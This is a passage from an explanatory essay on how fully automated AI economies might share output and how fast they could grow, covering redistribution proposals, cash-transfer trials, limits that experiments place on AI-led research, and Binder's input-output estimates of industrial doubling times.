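| 100 times larger | $12,000 trillion | 5% |
| 1,000 times larger | $120,000 trillion | 0.5% |

Governments in rich countries now collect about a third of output in taxes. At that rate, taxes could cover the payments once the world economy was 15 times its present size, but nothing would be left for other public spending. If the economy were 100 times its present size, owners could pay for everyone and still keep 95 times what the world produces now. How soon the economy could grow that much depends on how fast an automated industry could copy itself.

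People may not pay for something even when it costs them little. About 800 million people now live on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them another $3 a day would cost under $900 billion a year, or about 0.7% of world output, but the world has not done it. Rich democracies spend around a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and other support for their own people, but only about 0.3% of their income on foreign aid. If the owners of an economy 100 times larger gave away 0.3% of it, everyone on Earth would get about $4,500 a year. That would end most hunger, but it is far less than a wealthy person lives on.

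Voters could demand more redistribution, which Trammell and Patel think should become easier in a democracy because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work and people see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But only about one person in eight lives in a liberal democracy, and citizens of the countries that own the machines might not vote to support people in other countries.

Capital can also move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its taxes, so she puts all new investment into the other. She would need almost a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one if returns were 5% a year, but a year at most if they were 100%. Trammell and Patel conclude that a tax on capital would need worldwide coordination, which would be hard to achieve if the country that attracted the most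 capital could soon outgrow all the others.

Land is easier to tax than mobile capital because it cannot move. Trammell and Patel reject land and resource taxes as a way to limit inequality, because natural resources receive no more than 5% of income. But providing abundance is an easier goal than limiting inequality. In an economy 100 times larger, 5% of income is exactly the share required in the table. Governments would still have to collect nearly all of the income from natural resources and share it across borders.

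### Proposals for sharing the output

Current proposals give people either income or ownership. A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's output. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) favour a tax-funded basic income if all national income goes to the owners of capital.

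A public wealth fund, such as the one OpenAI proposed in April 2026, would own shares for citizens and pay them dividends. Alaska has done this on a small scale with its oil money since 1982, usually paying each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the income from it. A dividend set as a share of output would grow with the economy, but a fixed payment could lose value if AI companies bid up the price of land.

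Trammell and Patel want high, progressive taxes on capital, especially on large inheritances. Albrecht objects that while workers still depend on equipment, taxing capital reduces investment and therefore wages. Both could be right about different periods, and that would be a reason to build up a public fund early and raise taxes on capital only when few people depended on wages.

Some companies and founders have made their own commitments. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025 and gave the non-profit about 26% of the shares. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Such gifts could be enormous, but the donors choose who benefits, and OpenAI's restructuring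 shows that a company can change a promise before it has to keep it.

### What cash trials have found

Researchers have tested how people behave when they receive money without conditions:

- **Finland, 2017–2018.** The government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, whether or not they found work. In the second year they worked about six days more than a comparison group and reported better wellbeing. A change in the benefit rules that year makes the result on work harder to interpret.
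- **Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023.** OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The first group worked between one and two hours a week less than the second and spent much of that time on leisure.
- **Kenya, from 2018.** The charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in some villages about $22 a month for 12 years. After two years, researchers found no fall in the total amount of work, though many people had left paid jobs to run small businesses.

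These results suggest that a modest guaranteed income does not make most people stop working, but they don't show what people would do with $75,000 a year for life. Swedish lottery winners offer some evidence about larger sums. For every 100 kronor they won, their yearly earnings fell by about one krona, so even large prizes led most winners to cut back rather than stop.

We can learn less about a post-work economy from the trials than their designs might suggest. Because today's economy needs workers, most trials measured whether payments reduced work. If machines did all the necessary work, it would not matter if people stopped working. The harder question is whether owners would pay, and a trial funded by a government or charity cannot test that.

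### Would people stop working?

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that within a century people in advanced countries would be four to eight times richer and might work 15 hours a week. He was right about income, as output per person in the United States has since risen about sevenfold, but working hours have fallen much less than he predicted. American workers averaged roughly 2,300 hours a year around 1930 and now average about 1,800, or 35 hours a week over the whole year. German workers average about 1,340, or 26 hours a week.

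People have taken some of the gain in other ways, by studying for longer and spending many years in retirement. They have also chosen to buy more. As wages rise, an hour off costs more in lost pay, and central heating, foreign holidays and other things that Keynes's readers lived without come to seem normal. The reward for working has risen over the past 96 years, but full automation would lower it.

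Keynes also noticed that some wants depend on what other people have, and thought these might be insatiable. The economist Fred Hirsch later called the things that satisfy them positional goods. If a bay has room for 100 houses and 1,000 families want one, 900 will go without, however rich they all become. Robots could build identical houses, but only elsewhere. The best seats at a concert and first place in a competition are scarce in the same way. A society could therefore reach material abundance, as defined here, and its members could still compete fiercely over location and status.

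Today people can improve their position by working harder. If wages no longer mattered, a house on the bay would go to whoever started with the most capital, or to their heirs. Trammell and Patel note that a family that spent its fortune in such an economy could almost never earn it back.

Some paid work would probably survive because customers want a person to do it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, lists first among the things that might stay scarce the "relational sector", in which human contact is part of what the customer buys. Trammell and Korinek cite suggested examples, including childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. They add that people still spend a good deal on horses and sailing boats, long after engines replaced both.

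Restrepo is less sure that human contact will protect these jobs. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never gets tired and knows the patient perfectly, and asks who would insist on a human. The answer probably depends on whether the customer mainly wants a good result or wants a particular person to be involved. Someone with severe anxiety might choose the AI if it treated them better, but parents go to a school play to see their own child, so a better actor would be no substitute.

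How many people could earn a living this way depends on who has money to spend. If a few owners received almost all the income, the remaining workers would compete to serve them. If everyone received a dividend, people could pay one another for lessons, performances and care, and those who preferred not to work could live on the dividend.

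## How far thinking can replace experiments

How soon an AI could produce abundance depends partly on how much new technology it could work out without building and testing it. Reasoning can show what the known facts imply. Researchers need experiments when a fact is missing, or when the facts are known but the calculation is too large for any computer.

### Mathematics and simulation

Mathematicians rarely need a laboratory, and a computer can check a proof if somebody writes it in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from stated rules. Checking proofs was once a bottleneck. In 1998 Thomas Hales completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. After about four years, the referees were only 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hales then led a project to check it by computer, which finished in 2014.

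An AI that writes formal proofs can try many ideas and quickly learn which work. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) says that AI agents were solving several of the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős every month, some of them open for decades. Claude also improved a long-standing bound on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where checking is fast.

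Physicists know the equations that govern atoms, but the amount of calculation makes it hard for an AI to do chemistry from them alone. An exact description of n particles with two possible states each generally takes 2^n numbers. Fifty particles need about 10^15 numbers, and 300 need about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

Chemists therefore use approximations, and small errors matter. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in the energy with which a drug binds to its target changes the predicted binding strength tenfold. That error is less than 2% of the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms.

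Approximations are most reliable when researchers can compare them with past experiments. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on simulations, which its physicists can check against records of more than 1,000 earlier tests. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century.

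Anthropic tested how often two Claude models could design working minibinders, small proteins that latch onto a target protein. The models ran existing protein-design programs for a day or two with almost no human help. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 of the designs, which takes weeks. The models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and 354 of the designs (27%) bound, compared with the usual 10–15%. Anthropic left out a 16th target because its laboratory results were inconclusive. One model succeeded on a target where a generally more capable one had failed, and Anthropic does not know why.

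Based on these results, a laboratory would have to test about four designs for each success instead of seven to ten. But nearly three-quarters of the designs still failed after the models had screened them by computer.

### A vaccine designed in two days

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how little time design can take. The dates come mainly from Moderna (2020) and from the testimony of its president, Stephen Hoge, in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2021).

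| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the virus's sequence appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Scientists settle the vaccine's sequence | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna completes the first batch for trials | 27 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 29 May | The phase 2 trial begins, with 600 people | 139 |
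| 27 July | The phase 3 trial begins, with about 30,000 people | 198 |
| 30 November | Moderna announces that the vaccine is 94% effective | 324 |
| 18 December | American regulators authorise it | 342 |

If an AI had designed the vaccine instantly, authorisation would have come two days earlier. Trials in people took up most of the nine months between the first dose and authorisation.

*nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* describes the final trial, in which half of the 30,420 volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, in two doses 28 days apart. COVID-19 developed in 185 people on the placebo and 11 on the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented 1 − 11/185, or about 94%, of cases. The researchers had to wait for those 196 people to fall ill. With twice as many volunteers, that would have taken about half as long.

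Extra volunteers could not have shortened the 28 days between doses or the two months of follow-up. Together these take about three months, so Amodei's suggestion that two months would have been enough would have meant authorising the vaccine with less evidence about side effects. That might be justified in a pandemic. But even the full trial could miss rare harms. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as one in 5,000, at the usual 95% confidence. Doctors did not recognise that mRNA vaccines occasionally inflame the heart until millions of people had received them.

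The two days of design also depended on a decade of earlier experiments. Hoge told Congress that Moderna had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015 and had already identified the spike protein on the virus's surface as a good target. The company had also spent years developing fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells. A vaccine against a virus from an unfamiliar family would probably have taken longer.

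### A drug designed in eighteen months

Drugs for chronic diseases take longer to test because the diseases develop slowly. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs, and no existing drug reverses it. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein, TNIK, as a target and then to design a molecule, rentosertib, that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports roughly 18 months between finding the target and naming a candidate drug. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that this figure and an estimated cost of $150,000 both come from the industry itself.

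*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, after an earlier safety trial in 78 healthy people. The trial in patients also mainly tested safety, and between 71% and 83% of each group had at least one adverse event. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

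The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the 17 on the placebo. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the improvement over placebo statistically significant, but the published margins of error suggest that it fell just short of significance. A rough calculation from those margins gives a difference of 119 ml, with a 95% interval from about −10 to 250 ml, which includes zero.

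Xu and colleagues called for larger and longer trials. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes one that will compare a daily dose of the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, 47 Chinese centres will take part, and the main measure will be how fast patients' lung capacity declines. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. The trial's leader expects approval three to four years after the start of this phase if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

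If AI had found rentosertib in a day, patients might have had it 18 months sooner, but the last stage of trials alone should take at least three years. AI could help more by reducing failures. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach approval, and *AI Meets IPF*, the developers' own account, reported that no drug discovered by AI had yet got through all its trials. An AI that predicted failures better could lead to many more successful drugs each decade, even if each trial took as long as it does now.

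### The enzyme claim of September 2026

AI can also speed up the search for things worth testing, though a recent example shows that the speedup can be hard to measure. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first discovery from the company's new biology laboratory.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study, work that Anthropic said would take an expert weeks or months. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent found a string of short DNA repeats beside two genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic named the system ART. The company's early experiments suggest that ART might be programmable, like CRISPR, but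 the company does not know what ART does in nature. Independent scientists had not yet reviewed the work.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questions whether the AI made the discovery independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

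Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. If the model had somehow learned from Mestre's drafts, the 21 hours would greatly understate the work required. If it hadn't, the agents found in a day something that very few specialists had noticed. But comparing 21 hours with Mestre's four years would still be unfair, because he spent much of that time studying the enzymes after finding them. Biologists took about two decades after finding CRISPR's repeats to prove their purpose experimentally, and nobody has such proof for ART.

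### What could shorten testing

Suppose a project needs N rounds of experiments, and each round depends on the result of the one before. Each test takes d days, and people then need h days to interpret it and plan the next. With an AI that thinks s times faster, the project takes

T = N × (d + h/s)

This is Amdahl's law applied to research, except that a better thinker might also need fewer rounds. The table assumes that people need 30 days of thought per round and that the AI thinks 1,000 times faster.

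| Length of each test | People, 100 rounds | AI, 100 rounds | AI, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.5 years | 3.4 months | 10 days |
| 30 days | 16 years | 8 years | 10 months |
| 1 year | 108 years | 100 years | 10 years |

Fast thinking is enough to speed up a project greatly when tests are short, but when each test takes a year, the AI also has to finish in fewer rounds. It can do this by testing many designs at once, which requires more laboratory space and materials. It can also save time by overlapping steps. Moderna began expanding its factories before it knew whether its Covid-19 vaccine worked, and delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of 2020.

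Automated laboratories could reduce the time samples spend waiting for people. In Anthropic's chemistry test, the instruments needed minutes to measure a compound, but the contract laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement. Claude analysed the raw files in 23 minutes and got nearly the same figure for purity, 96.4% against 96.33%. A robot that runs continuously can work 168 hours a week instead of 40.

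Robots can produce results faster than anyone can interpret them correctly. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had discovered none, because most of the samples were probably known compounds. Anthropic is studying whether AI can run laboratory robots, according to The Insider, but human scientists currently carry out all its biology experiments.

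Doctors can sometimes measure an early marker instead of waiting for a slow result. Trials in the 1990s showed that drugs which reduced the amount of HIV in the blood also delayed AIDS and death, so regulators now accept the blood test as evidence that an HIV drug works. Other markers have misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In a later large trial, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. An AI could suggest new markers, but somebody would still have to check each one against the outcome that matters.

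Treatments with larger effects need smaller trials, which is one reason Amodei expects trials to get faster. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference δ between two groups of patients whose results vary with standard deviation σ, each group needs about

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

Detecting an effect one-tenth the size of the standard deviation of the outcome requires 1,600 people per group, and detecting an effect as large as the standard deviation requires 16. A small trial can recruit its patients quickly, but it still has to last as long as the treatment takes to work.

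### Waits that would remain

Waiting is hardest to avoid when testing treatments meant to extend life. An American aged 70 has roughly a 2% chance of dying within a year. To detect a one-fifth cut in this risk, researchers would need to observe about 630 deaths. If the treatment worked immediately, that would take about three and a half years with 10,000 volunteers, or about four months with 100,000.

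Such a trial would show that fewer people die at 70, but not that anyone can live to 150, as Amodei thinks people might. Proving that directly would take another 80 years, but good indirect evidence could come sooner. The risk of death doubles about every eight years in adult life, so if treated people reached 80 and still died at the rate of 70-year-olds, doctors would have strong reason to think the treatment had slowed ageing. They still wouldn't know whether it causes harms that take 30 years to appear.

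"Ageing clocks" use molecules in blood and other samples to estimate how far a body has aged. Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib reduced patients' biological age on six of them. The clocks might eventually provide early evidence that a treatment extends life, but nobody has yet shown that lowering the reading makes people live longer. Patients could choose to take a promising treatment before it was proven, so they might benefit decades before anyone could be sure that it worked.

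Engineers also have to find out how long new batteries and building materials last. They can often speed this up with heat, because many chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every extra 10 °C. With 40 °C of extra heat, 15 years of ageing would take about 11 months, but only if heat caused the same faults as time would.

### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing, the aim of molecular nanotechnology, is the hardest case because nobody has built even a simple general-purpose version. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and published detailed calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992). In his designs, tiny arms working in a vacuum press reactive molecules against exact spots on a surface, so bonds form only where the design requires them. The arms repeat this to build stiff materials such as diamond.

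Some of the obvious worries can be settled by calculation. Heat makes every arm vibrate, by an average distance of about

√(k_B T / stiffness)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would vibrate by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between bonded carbon atoms in diamond. A stiff enough arm could therefore aim accurately. Drexler calculated that a full system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so even if each arm placed a million atoms a second, the job would take about 5 × 10^15 arms. They would also give off heat, which limits how fast such machines could run.

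Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The "fat fingers" problem is that a reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and the arms needed to control them all would not fit, because the arms are made of atoms too. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom may bond to the arm and not come off.

Drexler replied that his machines would not need a finger for every atom. An arm would guide a whole reactive molecule, which would then bond through ordinary chemistry. He cited the ribosome, which assembles proteins in every living cell, as a working molecular machine. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead.

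Smalley's "fingers" are a poor description of Drexler's designs, but his question about chemistry was fair. Drexler had calculated that certain reactions should work, without showing that they work reliably, billions of times in a row. Experiments have provided some support. In 2003 physicists in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, though moving atoms one at a time is very far from running a factory.

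*A Matter of Size*, a 2006 review of nanotechnology by a committee of the US National Academies, considered the dispute over molecular manufacturing. It found that theorists could calculate what such systems might do, but that nobody could reliably predict their error rates, speed or efficiency, or which line of research would lead to them. The committee did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could link their models to experimental demonstrations. Twenty years later, nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose molecular manufacturing system.

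A superintelligence might calculate far more of this than people can, and it could choose another route. In 1981 Drexler suggested starting with designed proteins, which AI is now much better at making. But even with proteins, testing would save a great deal of effort. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and each untested design has a 27% chance of working, like the minibinders. The complete machine would work about twice in a million attempts. If the builders could test each part separately, they would need only about 40 tests on average to find a working design for all ten. To skip those tests, the AI would have to be almost certain that every part would work.

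### What would settle the question

To fill the gap it sees in such forecasts, the difficulty of particular technologies, Epoch AI proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose one technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onward.
2. State what the AIs are like, including how many there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control.
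3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The nearest work is exploratory engineering, in which researchers look for a plausible way to build something that nobody can build yet. For example, Armstrong and Sandberg started from a 1980s probe design and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. Epoch AI wants studies like this to include explicit assumptions about AI, and knows of only one public example, Binder's work on solar power.

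The third step is the hardest because researchers rarely know in advance how many rounds of experiments a new technology will need. An estimate made today for molecular manufacturing could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But it would show whether the answer depended mainly on the number of AIs, the length of each test or the number of rounds, and people could then debate that factor.

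Experiments can also directly measure how far thinking can replace testing. Researchers could ask an AI to predict the results of new experiments, record the predictions and then run the experiments. If 95% of AI-designed proteins worked on unfamiliar targets, laboratories could skip most of their screening. For drugs, the best measure would be how many AI-designed candidates pass their final trials, but those results will take years. For molecular manufacturing, researchers would have to build a small structure to an exact design and count the errors.

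Laboratories could start recording now how many rounds of testing AI-led projects need compared with similar projects led by people. A steady fall in this ratio as models improved would support the fast forecasts long before anyone built the technologies in them. If the ratio hardly changed, faster thinking would save little time, because the AIs would still have to wait for test results.

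## How fast an automated industry could copy itself

Even after a new technology has passed its tests, existing factories could not quickly produce enough of it for eight billion people. The speed of any transformation therefore depends on how fast factories and machines can produce more of themselves.

### Why workers limit growth today

Imagine an economy with 100 identical machines and 100 people to operate them. In a year, one machine can make four tonnes of steel, build two new machines or produce goods for people. Each new machine needs three tonnes of steel, and a tenth of all machines wear out every year.

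The owners need ten replacement machines a year. Five machines can build them, and another seven or eight can supply the steel. The rest make goods for people. The owners could build many more machines, but they would have nobody to operate the extra ones.

Now suppose the machines operate themselves. If 60 of the 100 make steel, they produce 240 tonnes a year, just enough for the other 40 to build 80 new machines. Ten machines wear out each year, so the stock grows at a rate of 70% a year. Because each new machine starts work immediately, growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in ln 2 / 0.7 years, or about one year.

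The workshop can grow this fast only if its owners divide the machines correctly. If only 20 made steel, there would be enough steel for 27 new machines a year, and most of the workshop would be idle. The owners also have to give up making anything for people.

The real economy is much more like the version with human operators. Binder notes that we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument earlier in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias, writing that factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that we cannot produce workers nearly so fast.

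Hanson's estimate of "weeks" is plausible for some individual industries. Binder's figures in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* imply that American machine-tool makers could produce enough in about four weeks to replace their own equipment. But to double, an economy would also have to copy its mines, power stations, roads and buildings, which takes much longer.

### From the toy economy to the American one

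Binder, who trained as a physicist and works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did this calculation for the whole American economy in a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The series uses input-output tables, developed by the economist Wassily Leontief in the 1930s, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for steel, for example, give the value of the coal and electricity that go into each dollar's worth of steel.

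If an economy reinvests everything and all its industries grow at the same rate g, its output has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car, and Dx is what replaces worn-out equipment and buildings. B gives the stock of equipment and buildings that each industry needs per dollar of output, so gBx is the amount that must be added each year for output to grow at rate g. The largest g that balances the equation is called the von Neumann growth rate. In the toy economy it is 0.7.

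Binder's full calculation uses 398 industries from the official American tables for 2017 and government data on about 60 types of equipment and structures. Together with public roads, water systems and power plants, the equipment and structures are worth about $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures lose 2–4%. Assuming that labour is free and factories keep their present hours, the calculation gives a growth rate of 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years.

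He then ran the factories for longer and added the costs one at a time. Each cell gives the annual growth rate and the doubling time.

| Assumption added | Day and night, with normal stops for maintenance | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mines and fuel producers need twice as much capital | 0.70 (1 year) | 1.20 (7 months) |
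| New factories and equipment take time to start work | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two columns, because robots could maintain machines faster than people do, but furnaces would still have to cool and tools would still wear out. He also checked 18 rich countries with coarser data. Without Britain and Ireland, whose figures looked faulty, the average rate with free labour and present working hours was 0.54, the same as the United States' rate in that data. Germany's was the lowest, at 0.39.

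None of these rates requires a new invention beyond the AI and robots, but the makeup of the economy would be very different. Machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. Robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

### Dearer robots

Binder prices a robot body at $30,000 and assumes that it does the work of about four full-time employees because it runs almost nonstop. At $30 an hour, a robot that did one person's work around the clock would earn back its price in six weeks. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre, where a server with eight chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply. One such server replaces 130 workers. That number depends on an estimate of how much computation a brain does, and plausible estimates differ by up to a factor of about 10,000.

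In Binder's revised model, if robots cost ten times as much and the AI needed ten times as many computers, the growth rate would fall by about 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 18. That seems significant, although his August essay says a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. The economy would still double far faster than it ever has. In a reply to readers, Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher "could be a strong drag", but he expects the drag to be short because the cost of running an AI of a given ability keeps falling.

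### Construction delays

A factory produces nothing while it is going up, and the faster an economy grows, the more it loses by waiting. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with an economy that has a single product. Suppose its capital produces r times its own value each year, and new capital takes L years to start work. Ignoring wear, the growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

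With r at 0.7 and no delay, this economy doubles in a year. A six-month delay raises the doubling time to 1.3 years, and a two-year delay raises it to 2.0. Better machines also help less when delays are long. Doubling r would halve the doubling time with no delay, but would only cut it from 2.0 years to 1.4 with a two-year delay. An AI that invented much more productive machines would therefore speed up growth less if it couldn't also build them faster.

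Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders add materials gradually, so the average part sits unused for roughly half of the construction time. Binder's main estimate uses an average delay of six months for structures, equivalent to a one-year build, and one month for equipment. If the average delay for structures were two years, the economy would double in about a year and a half.

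These delays exclude any wait for permits. Binder's later version of the model removes regulatory time and cuts construction times to the fastest ever achieved. It keeps some physical waits, such as the time concrete takes to set, that no amount of robot labour could remove.

### Ore, oil and electricity

Growth also uses up the best deposits. If the metal content of an ore halves, miners must process twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that copper mines would need twice as much equipment per tonne in an economy five times larger, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times larger. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though, and iron is plentiful. He finds that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02, because metal mining is a small part of the economy.

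Oil is a more serious problem. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable supply, and Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

He therefore also models an all-electric economy. At the costs American government researchers project for 2030, solar power with four hours of battery storage gives a growth rate of 0.45, and nuclear power gives 0.50. Fossil fuels at today's costs give 0.79. The electric economy grows more slowly because power plants need so much capital, and with today's technology a solar system takes more than a year to return what went into building it.

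This weakens the case for the headline doubling time of 1.2 years. To allow for depletion and the switch to clean power, Binder doubles the capital that mines and fuel producers need, which lowers the growth rate only to 0.70. His estimate of the growth rate with solar power and batteries is much lower. If construction delays reduced that estimate by the same proportion as the main one, the rate would be about 0.38 and the economy would double in 1.8 years. Binder's August essay similarly puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

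### How much people would consume

The last row of the table allows for consumption with a standard formula from economics,

growth = (g − ρ) / η

where ρ measures how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Binder's results fit a ρ of 10% a year and an η of 1.5, which imply that people reinvest a little over half of their net output. If they reinvested only a fifth, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to about six.

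Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment up. At a growth rate of 0.8, a country that reinvested everything would, after two years, produce twice as much as a rival that started out equal but reinvested half. But the country reinvesting everything would also give its people less in the meantime, so the conditions most likely to produce very fast growth could delay its benefits for ordinary people.

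### Could better methods go faster?

Companies chose today's methods when workers were expensive and investors could wait decades for a return. If labour were nearly free and capital doubled every year, other methods would pay better. In the third part of his series, Binder considers several changes that need no new technology:

- Companies would no longer need offices, canteens, drivers' cabs or payroll departments.
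- AIs could run the average factory more like the best ones in its industry.
- Builders could make cheap equipment that soon wears out. During the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, an economy that doubled yearly would grow a billionfold, so nearly all of the machine's useful work would come when it no longer mattered.
- Factories could return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. American companies have spent decades replacing workers with machines, and the growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947 as a result.

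With these changes, Binder's central estimate for the doubling time is four to eight months. He is most confident about removing what exists only for human workers, which alone would bring the doubling time to about nine months. His estimates for the other changes depend on rough figures for how far engineers could cut the cost of each type of equipment, or on comparisons between goods made 70 years apart.

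An engineer who commented on the third part suggested building small machines, because many industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size. He calculated a doubling time of about five weeks for a miniature economy, which could later build full-sized equipment. He admitted that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and nobody has tried to miniaturize a whole industry.

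### The slow start

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The real economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories, like the toy economy with only 20 machines making steel. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how long correcting the mix would take. It uses 71 industries instead of 398 and assumes that a planner aims for the fastest growth without letting present consumption fall.

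Machinery and metal production double within months, partly because they start small. Energy production takes longest to double because it is already a large industry and power stations are expensive. Every other industry needs energy, so Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

| Delay before new capital starts work | Most of output that goes to investment | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
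|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Six months | 50% | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| One year | 30% | 6.7 years | More than 3 years |

These times assume that factories run day and night. At today's operating hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even with no delays. Converting old buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because most are still in use and houses are poorly suited to making steel.

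In a simpler version of the model, the economy would not need a planner. If investors put 13% of output into fully automated industry each year, the economy would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it would still double in about 12, because the automated part would grow mainly by reinvesting its own output. A cautious society that let a small automated sector grow freely would therefore delay the change by only a few years.

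The early years might not feel like abundance. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. Factories might even hire more people for a while. The planner in his model keeps total consumption at today's level, but in a real market people with low incomes might be able to afford less.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

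Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate a similar starting speed using simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect three stages.

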